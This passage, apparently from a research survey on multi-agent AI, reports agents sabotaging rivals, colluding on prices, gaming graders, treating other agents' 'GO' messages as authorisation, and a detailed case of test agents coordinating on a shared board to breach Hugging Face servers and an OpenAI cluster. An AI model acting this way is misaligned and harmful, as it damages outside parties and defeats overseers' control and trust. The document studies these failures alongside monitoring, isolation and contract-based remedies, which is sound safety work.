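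Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Greater capability also had drawbacks, because agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

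The set-up made a conflict of goals inevitable, but an agent could have stopped and asked a human what to do instead of resorting to sabotage. Testing one agent on the same task would not have revealed the sabotage, because there would have been no other agent to sabotage. But the underlying flaw may have been present in the agents before they interacted. To check, a simple script or a person could repeatedly undo a lone agent's work. If the agent responded by disabling accounts, other agents would be only one possible trigger.

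Anthropic also studied agents with compatible goals, having swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and then abandoned many of the changes that clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, which is another reason to doubt that a leader alone is enough. The games were poor in every version of the experiment.

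Another experiment isolates the effect of discussion more cleanly. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each also had private facts, and together these favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of runs, and groups using the other models in only 17% to 36%. Each group collectively had the same facts as the single agent, so its worse performance came from failing to share them or give them enough weight.

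Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When a group had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million got through. In a simulated market, three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which benefited their principals at the customers' expense. Anthropic inferred that sellers colluded even without a private channel because they matched each other's public prices to the penny. That evidence is weaker, since sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices in a competitive market.

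Teams did not do worse on every task. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while independent agents found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. Within the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient, but they found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The agents in the swarm could specialise without depending on each other's work, which probably made this task much easier to share than a game.

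### Interaction or existing flaws

Großmann cautions in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the agents in Shen and colleagues' teams may have had flaws before they interacted. The same caveat applies equally to *Worse Together* and to Anthropic's experiments. It matters little to developers, who have to rely on tests because they cannot establish perfect alignment. The experiments are evidence against assuming that an agent will behave as well in a team as it does when tested alone. Opus 4.1 would have passed a test on the bank's request, but a team of Opus 4.1 agents wrote the predatory plan.

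The results for Opus 4.5 partly support both sides. The ethics gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis task, as one would expect if flaws in the older model had caused it. In the news task, however, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.21, so the gap between them did not shrink. Better individual alignment made those teams safer, but a single agent's score would still have overestimated the team's.

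Differences in roles also complicate the comparison, because Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the whole request but gave many team members only a narrow assignment. An agent asked only for revenue projections might ignore ethics even if it had no colleagues. To separate the effect of narrow roles from that of working with other agents, one could give a lone agent each assignment in turn and see whether it objects. If it doesn't, the division of labour is enough to explain the result, without any conversation between agents. But the division of labour could not explain why some agents cut objectors out of their emails, since a lone agent has no colleagues to exclude. Nor could it explain an agent joining in misconduct because its peers do, as one OpenAI agent did in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

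*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a study with a clearer starting point. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and they show that pressure to conform can drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Interaction clearly causes this change, but holding to a default opinion is a much narrower notion of alignment than serving a principal well.

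A group can also do worse than it should with hardly any interaction. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents had nine jobs to place and two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. In all 24 runs in which the agents shared the record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight. Estimates of how often agents chose each option, combined with the assumption that they chose independently, were enough to account for the average loss. A developer could therefore have predicted the problem by testing a single agent many times, but only if they also considered what would happen when every copy made the same choice.

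## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they formed a group on their own, unlike the teams in the experiments above, which researchers had assembled.

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. This was too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.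 They found several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

### From impossible tasks to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

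OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents within a few days. They all used the same internal service for installing software, and some agents that were stuck found they could leave messages there. On 8 July, one of them asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool the grader, and many hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

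The attack peaked on 11 and 12 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out on 13 July, without knowing whose they were. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its network, and linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

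### How the agents influenced each other

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

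It is unclear how many agents reasoned this way. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. The AI classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR didn't check these classifications in detail. Even agents that never mentioned their peers' example relied on the credentials and methods those peers had posted.

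Some agents also treated messages from peers as orders. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test software. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. Others put the group before their own tasks. One agent still had a large computing budget but, after its peers urged it, agreed to end its run early because doing so might reveal something about the grader to the rest.

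The agents occasionally held each other back. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But METR found none that alerted a human and only three to six that considered it, including one that reasoned, "We can notify? No user."

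### Other explanations for the attack

OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had intentionally left its usual safeguards off. The monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct weren't running either. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this.

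The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Such agents may have needed little persuasion, and their peers' example may only have given them an excuse. The 90% figure applies to agents that had found the board and stayed for hours. Most of the agents OpenAI started never used the board.

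Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and cooperate with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own communication channels, and the training then reinforced this behavior. Other companies' models may do this too. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

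### Experiments on how cheating spreads

To separate peer influence from selection, a researcher has to control which agents see others cheat. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

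Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents. Each agent could see the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

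Comparing 94% with 7% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams' instructions included a sentence saying that the check accepted any code that passed the tests, and when Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The comparison with 4% is also weak because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempted one to cheat probably tempted the others. A later experiment avoids both difficulties by varying only the number of accepted cheats shown. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

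| | No cheat shown | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and a single example accounts for most of it.

Rejecting the cheat gave only weak protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, though the reviewer's rejection was nearly always attached. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Rejection may have had little effect because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

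Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came early. When agents saw one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

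Some of these agents must have started cheating independently, because the planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 2% of the network. They may have been reacting to seeing honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when they had no earlier work to see. The spread of cheating also depended on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

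These results make it more believable that peers changed what the agents on the message board did, rather than merely giving them an excuse. They can't show how much of the attack was due to peers. An agent that tailors a program to a faulty test might still refuse to break into another company's servers, which is a much larger step.

### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. A bad idea can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can set off the same behaviour in all of them.

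Both probably played a part. The message board spread ideas, but some agents also had the same idea separately. Agents had set up a different board five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents independently invented private mailboxes. Blocking messages would therefore not have removed every correlation, because the agents would still have been copies with similar inclinations facing similar impossible tasks.

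Estimates of risk depend on whether the agents' choices are independent. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about ten would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. If the agents are copies in the same situation, the 1% could instead mean that nearly all of them join in one of every hundred such situations. The average number joining is about ten in both cases, but hundreds would join the same attack only in the second.

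Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Vaid's results give this some support, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model from a different developer is not necessarily safer.

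### The missing institutions

The agents had their own institutions. Coordinators assigned work, and agents could call for a hold or veto a proposal. On 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These arrangements mostly helped the agents collude against OpenAI's wishes. A signature on the "GO" message would have shown who sent it, but not that the sender had any right to authorise an attack. A guard that accepted approval only from a person outside the group might have stopped that agent, if the guard ran somewhere the agents could not tamper with it.

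Enforced separation would probably have made the biggest difference. OpenAI relied on the agents being isolated but gave them a shared service through which they could communicate. Without a shared channel, one agent's discovery could not have reached hundreds of others. A single agent might still have escaped and caused harm, but METR judges that the group reached milestones that an agent of similar ability working alone probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

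Monitoring could also have changed the outcome, but only if someone had acted on the alerts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, and people had already missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that ExploitGym agents were using one, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI accidentally erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage, and it resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the board's significance. A clear rule about who had to stop a test, and on what evidence, might have prevented the attack even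 without better monitors.

The agents also lacked a good way to give up. If they'd had a channel for reporting broken tasks, some of them might have used it instead of looking for the board. Vaid's experiments suggest that the option alone is not enough, since many agents cheated even though they were instructed to stop and explain. Agents would probably need training that rewards them for using the channel.

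OpenAI has started to change all of these things. It is isolating risky tests more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a test and who may restart it, and is training models to report broken tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Hugging Face has fixed the flaws that let the agents in, and has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

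## Contracts and mediators in games between language models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face built their own institutions, which mostly helped them do harm. The people who run a system can instead set up institutions before the agents interact. One of the simplest is a contract that changes what each agent gains from its choices.

In the shared-server example, two firms' agents can each hold back or grab capacity, and grabbing always pays. Suppose both firms sign a contract under which a firm whose agent grabs owes the other firm 3. If both agents grab, the debts cancel. The payoffs, with firm A's first, become:

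| | Agent B holds back | Agent B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| **Agent A grabs** | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |

If agent B holds back, firm A now gets 3 when its own agent holds back and 2 when it grabs. If agent B grabs, firm A gets 3 when its own agent holds back, all of it from the fine, and 1 when it grabs. Holding back is therefore better for firm A whatever agent B does, and the same is true for firm B, even though each agent still serves only its own firm.

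The fine has to exceed 2, which is what an agent gains by grabbing when the other holds back. With a fine of 1.5, grabbing would still bring 3.5 in that case, compared with 3 for holding back. Both firms should want to sign, since they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. But the contract takes effect only if both sign, so a firm that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. Mutual refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, though the firms could probably avoid it easily if they can talk.

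### Mediators

Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a different arrangement, the mediator, in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan of action and then acts for any player who chooses to delegate to it. In the server example, the mediator could plan to hold back for both agents if both delegate, and to grab for an agent that delegates alone.

If agent B delegates, firm A gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. If agent B acts for itself, the mediator grabs for firm A, which is firm A's best choice. So delegating is never worse than acting alone, and it is better when the other agent delegates.

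Mediation involves no payments, which helps when the parties have no way to pay each other. The firms must trust the mediator to follow its plan and to know who has delegated. A bad equilibrium also remains here, because if agent B grabs, firm A gets 1 whether its agent delegates or grabs.

### Formal contracts for learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended contracts to agents that learn by trial and error in games with many steps. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between the agents, based on the state of the game and the agents' actions. If every agent accepts, the rule applies for the rest of the game. In one test game, apples grow only while a river is clean, but cleaning it brings no reward, so selfish agents don't do it. With a contract, an agent that eats apples can offer another agent some of its reward for each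 piece of waste that agent removes.

The paper's main theorem is that, with such contracts, selfish agents achieve the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proposer can demand terms that the others are only just willing to accept. It then keeps everything the contract adds to the total, so it wants the total as large as possible. In the server example, agent A could add a signing fee of 2 to the contract, which would leave firm A with 5 and firm B with 1, the same as firm B gets without a contract.

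The conditions are demanding. Every agent must see the full state of the game, and the contract must be able to depend on everything the agents do, or at least on later events that reveal who deviated. The possible contracts must include transfers as large as the maximum reward an agent could collect over the whole game. Only one agent may propose a contract, because some equilibria can be wasteful with two or more proposers. The claim about every equilibrium also seems to need the assumption that agents accept a contract whenever they would benefit from doing so if their own vote were decisive. Without this assumption, universal refusal is an equilibrium for the same reason as in the server example, since the paper's definitions have all agents vote at once.

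Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. In the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, agents with contracts earned far more total reward than agents trained separately. In three longer games, agents with contracts and a special training method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller whose objective was the highest total reward.

### The CoopEval experiment

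Language models are not trained for one particular game, so they have to understand a contract from a description. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this, and compared contracts and mediators with two older ways of sustaining cooperation.

They used four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
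- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise, both start from the lower number, and whoever named it takes 2 points from the other. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
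- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 in the other's business, which quadruples the money. The other player decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all fairly old models by now. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. Nearly every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

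Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners every round. In one version they saw the partner's recent record, and in a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The models wrote the contracts and mediators themselves, with each player proposing one. A contract specified, for each action, how much a player taking it would receive from or pay to the others. A mediator specified the action it would take for the players that delegated to it, depending on how many did. The players could then vote for any number of proposals, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player then signed it, while each player decided individually whether to delegate to a winning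 mediator.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, that outcome can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repetition or the fuller version of reputation. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the experiment tests whether the models reach the better one.

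Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time. For the mechanisms, Tewolde and colleagues mainly report payoffs rather than cooperation rates. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are the paper's average payoffs converted to this scale.

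| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

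Contracts had the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition did best.

Reputation did surprisingly badly, and it did worse when models had more information. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas a model has to work out what a partner's history implies. Tewolde also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. For example, players could vote on contracts and mediators but had no way to agree on how to judge a bad record.

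These averages include some models that played poorly. To see what would happen if users moved to more successful models, Tewolde and colleagues ran a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, average payoffs reached 99% to 100% under repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. (The method doesn't work for reputation.) Much of the earlier difference between these three mechanisms therefore depended on which models were playing. The simulation only changes how common the six models are, so it doesn't test how well the mechanisms would withstand a model trained to exploit them.

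One player can also do badly even when the average payoff across players is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point that each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's results varied a lot between repetitions, so its true average could be much higher or lower. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that other agents could exploit.

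Some researchers doubt that such games are worth much more effort. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* proposes identifying which properties of agents lead to good or bad outcomes and testing agents for those properties. That would help developers choose what to train for. CoopEval's comparison is more useful to a marketplace operator who can't control which agents join.

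### Bad terms and refusals

A contract can fail because its terms are bad or because someone won't sign. Bad terms were the bigger problem in the trust game, where only 50% to 67% of most models' proposed contracts made cooperation stable, though 83% of Claude's did. By contrast, 94% of proposals in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

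The trust game may be harder because it needs a much larger fine. A fine of 2 is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust game a player gains 10 by keeping the proceeds after its partner has invested, so a fine below 10 leaves it with a reason to defect.

Refusal was a smaller problem for contracts. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's vote 70% to 90% of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often. The trust game was again the exception, with players agreeing on a proposal less often.

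Both problems affected mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model often proposed mediators that didn't work. GPT-4o and Qwen also often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the public goods game, a mediator that cooperates only when all three players delegate fails if one player refuses, which may partly explain why mediators did so much worse than contracts there.

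### Who carries out the contract

CoopEval assumes that the contract is enforced. The program running the game knows every action and adjusts the points, so no agent can hide a breach or withhold points it owes. Christoffersen and colleagues make the same assumption and note that "breaking" a contract has no meaning in their model. In practice, the two firms would need someone to establish whose agent had grabbed capacity and to collect the fine.

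*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much enforcement matters. Five models played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose between high and low effort, and no contract could depend on effort. In some games, the agents negotiated an agreement that they knew nobody would enforce. In others, a coding agent turned their agreement into a program that changed the payoffs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. A third group, labelled "base", apparently received neither instruction. The table gives the share of games that ended with the highest possible total payoff.

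| | Selfish instruction | Base | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced agreement** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

When the models had the selfish instruction, unenforced agreements affected only one of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, which accounts for the entire 10.4%. For agents without special instructions, a promise worked as well as an enforced contract. But a firm usually can't tell what instructions a stranger's agent has, so it would be unwise to rely on promises alone.

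One possible enforcer is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can rewrite it. In the server example, each firm would deposit 3 with the program when it signs. If firm A's agent grabs capacity, the program pays firm A's deposit to firm B without waiting for firm A's consent or a court order. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list commitment devices, which are tools for enforcing commitments between agents, among the shared systems that agents could need. They expect these to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

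With a smart contract, the firms no longer have to trust each other to pay, but they do have to trust that the program has no serious bugs and that enough of the computers running the blockchain follow its rules. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that commitment devices can also have problems with privacy, integrity and strategic behaviour by users or mediators. Privacy is a problem because anyone can read the deposits and terms on a typical public blockchain, and a competitor could learn from them how much the two firms expect to gain from cooperating.

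Manipulation is a problem because someone has to decide which transactions enter the ledger and in what order. The main example in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* is maximal extractable value, the profit that can be made from this power. If an agent offers to buy an asset, whoever orders the transactions can buy it first and sell it to the agent at a higher price. Such systems have millions to billions of dollars at stake. Experience with them is still useful to AI researchers because few laboratory tests of cooperation face attackers with so much to gain.

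A third problem is that a smart contract has no direct access to facts outside the blockchain. It can move the deposits, but someone has to report which agent grabbed capacity, and a false report triggers the same payment as a true one. The server's operator could report it, but then both firms have to trust the operator. Proof-carrying contracts, discussed later, are meant to enforce agreements about actions outside a blockchain. A fine also can't be larger than the firm's deposit.

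### Whether incentives are enough

Even a perfectly enforced contract can't penalize behavior that the enforcer can't detect. Suppose the two firms' agents write software together, and their contract can depend on whether each agent delivers its part but not on how carefully it tests the code. Each agent's careful testing costs its own firm 2 and brings each firm 1.5. If both agents test carefully, each firm gains 1, and if neither does, each gains nothing. But whatever the other agent does, an agent saves its own firm a net 0.5 by skipping the tests. No fine for late or missing work changes this, because an agent that delivers on time owes the same whether or not it tested the code.

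Huang and colleagues generalise this problem. They assume that, in some situations that can arise, no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and they prove that selfish agents then do worse on average than they could, whichever available contract they use. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the results about when the assumption holds are more informative. It holds when a defector leaves the same evidence as a cooperator, as in the testing example, or when the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from defecting, as it would be for the server if the enforcer could collect only 1.

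Their remedy is to build prosocial agents, which also give weight to other parties' welfare. In the testing example, careful testing would lower the payoff of the agent's own firm by 0.5 and raise the other firm's by 1.5, so an agent would test carefully if it valued the other firm's benefit at more than a third of its own firm's.

The experiment shows the predicted gap. Under enforced contracts, agents instructed to be selfish cooperated 82% of the time where the contract could reward it, but often made little effort. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank to 16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

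The evidence that prosocial agents are necessary is weaker. Huang and colleagues told the prosocial agents to maximise the group's payoff, so the agents' near-perfect scores mostly show that they followed the instruction. The researchers conclude that most current models would not close the gap without such an intervention. Yet with enforced contracts, the base agents reached the best outcome in 87% of games, within about 13 percentage points of the prosocial agents.

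The agents also wrote some poor contracts. In a game where they fished from a shared pond, selfish agents with enforced contracts often set catch limits far below what the fish could sustain. When the fish grew back at a predictable rate, the contracts made the stock last about 8 months instead of 6, but the total catch was lower than with no contract. Agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds when their contract was provably inefficient. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that incentives erode as participants adapt, and that institutions stop working if they aren't updated. Agents that leave bad terms in place for months would be poorly prepared to make those updates.

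Contracts also become harder to write when the parties don't know each other's payoffs. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. In general, no trading rule can give both a reason to be honest, leave neither worse off than not trading, work without an outside subsidy, and achieve every worthwhile trade. CoopEval avoids this difficulty because every player knows all the payoffs. Real firms' agents would often have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the server.

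*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, by Huang and colleagues, grants that the gap disappears if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if fines can be large enough and depend on the right facts. The preprint says that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss, while the abstract on the conference's website has the more cautious "no common mechanism". Defenders of contracts can also cite Maskin and Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to write a contract based on the payoffs they expect, provided they can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that people can meet these conditions. Software agents might rule out renegotiation more easily by using a smart contract that nobody can change, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

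Tewolde objects to relying on prosocial agents mainly because nobody can ensure that every agent in an open market has the same moral instructions. Even if they all did, agents under pressure to earn more might stop following them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse while gaining more than the others.

Prosocial agents could also harm outsiders. Those in this experiment maximised the total payoff of the players, and two sellers that did the same might agree to overcharge their customers. Avoiding this would require an objective that covers everyone an agent's actions affect, which is much harder to specify than the sum of two payoffs.

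Contracts and prosocial agents can still complement each other. Contracts can cover what an enforcer can check, and the agents' own motives can cover some of the rest. Between strangers, this requires each side to have evidence of how the other's agent makes decisions. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could read each other's source code before cooperating.

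## Agents that read each other's programs before acting

Two firms that can read each other's code could build a promise to cooperate into the code itself. Game theorists study this with games where each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before choosing an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. Programs that cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma can form a program equilibrium, even without fines or a mediator.

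### Cooperating only with a copy

In the shared-server example, suppose both firms submit the same program, which holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and grabs otherwise. The texts match, so both agents hold back and each firm gets 3. If firm B submits anything else, the texts differ and firm A's program grabs. Firm B then gets 1 if its new program grabs and 0 if it holds back, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does firm A.

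Other researchers had described this rule in the 1980s. Tennenholtz added a general theorem that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by each choosing an action, possibly at random, as long as no player gets less than it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down. That minimum is 1 in the server example, so the firms' payoffs can be unequal. If agent A grabs half the time and agent B always holds back, firm A averages 4 and firm B 1.5. Firm B still wouldn't gain by submitting a different program, because firm A's program would then always grab.

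The rule is brittle. If firm B's programmer adds a single space, the program works the same, but the texts no longer match and both agents grab. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of acceptable programs would help, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. Checking what the other program does is more robust than comparing its text.

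### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. FairBot holds back if it finds one and grabs otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on the other's, so it seems that both could just as easily grab as hold back.

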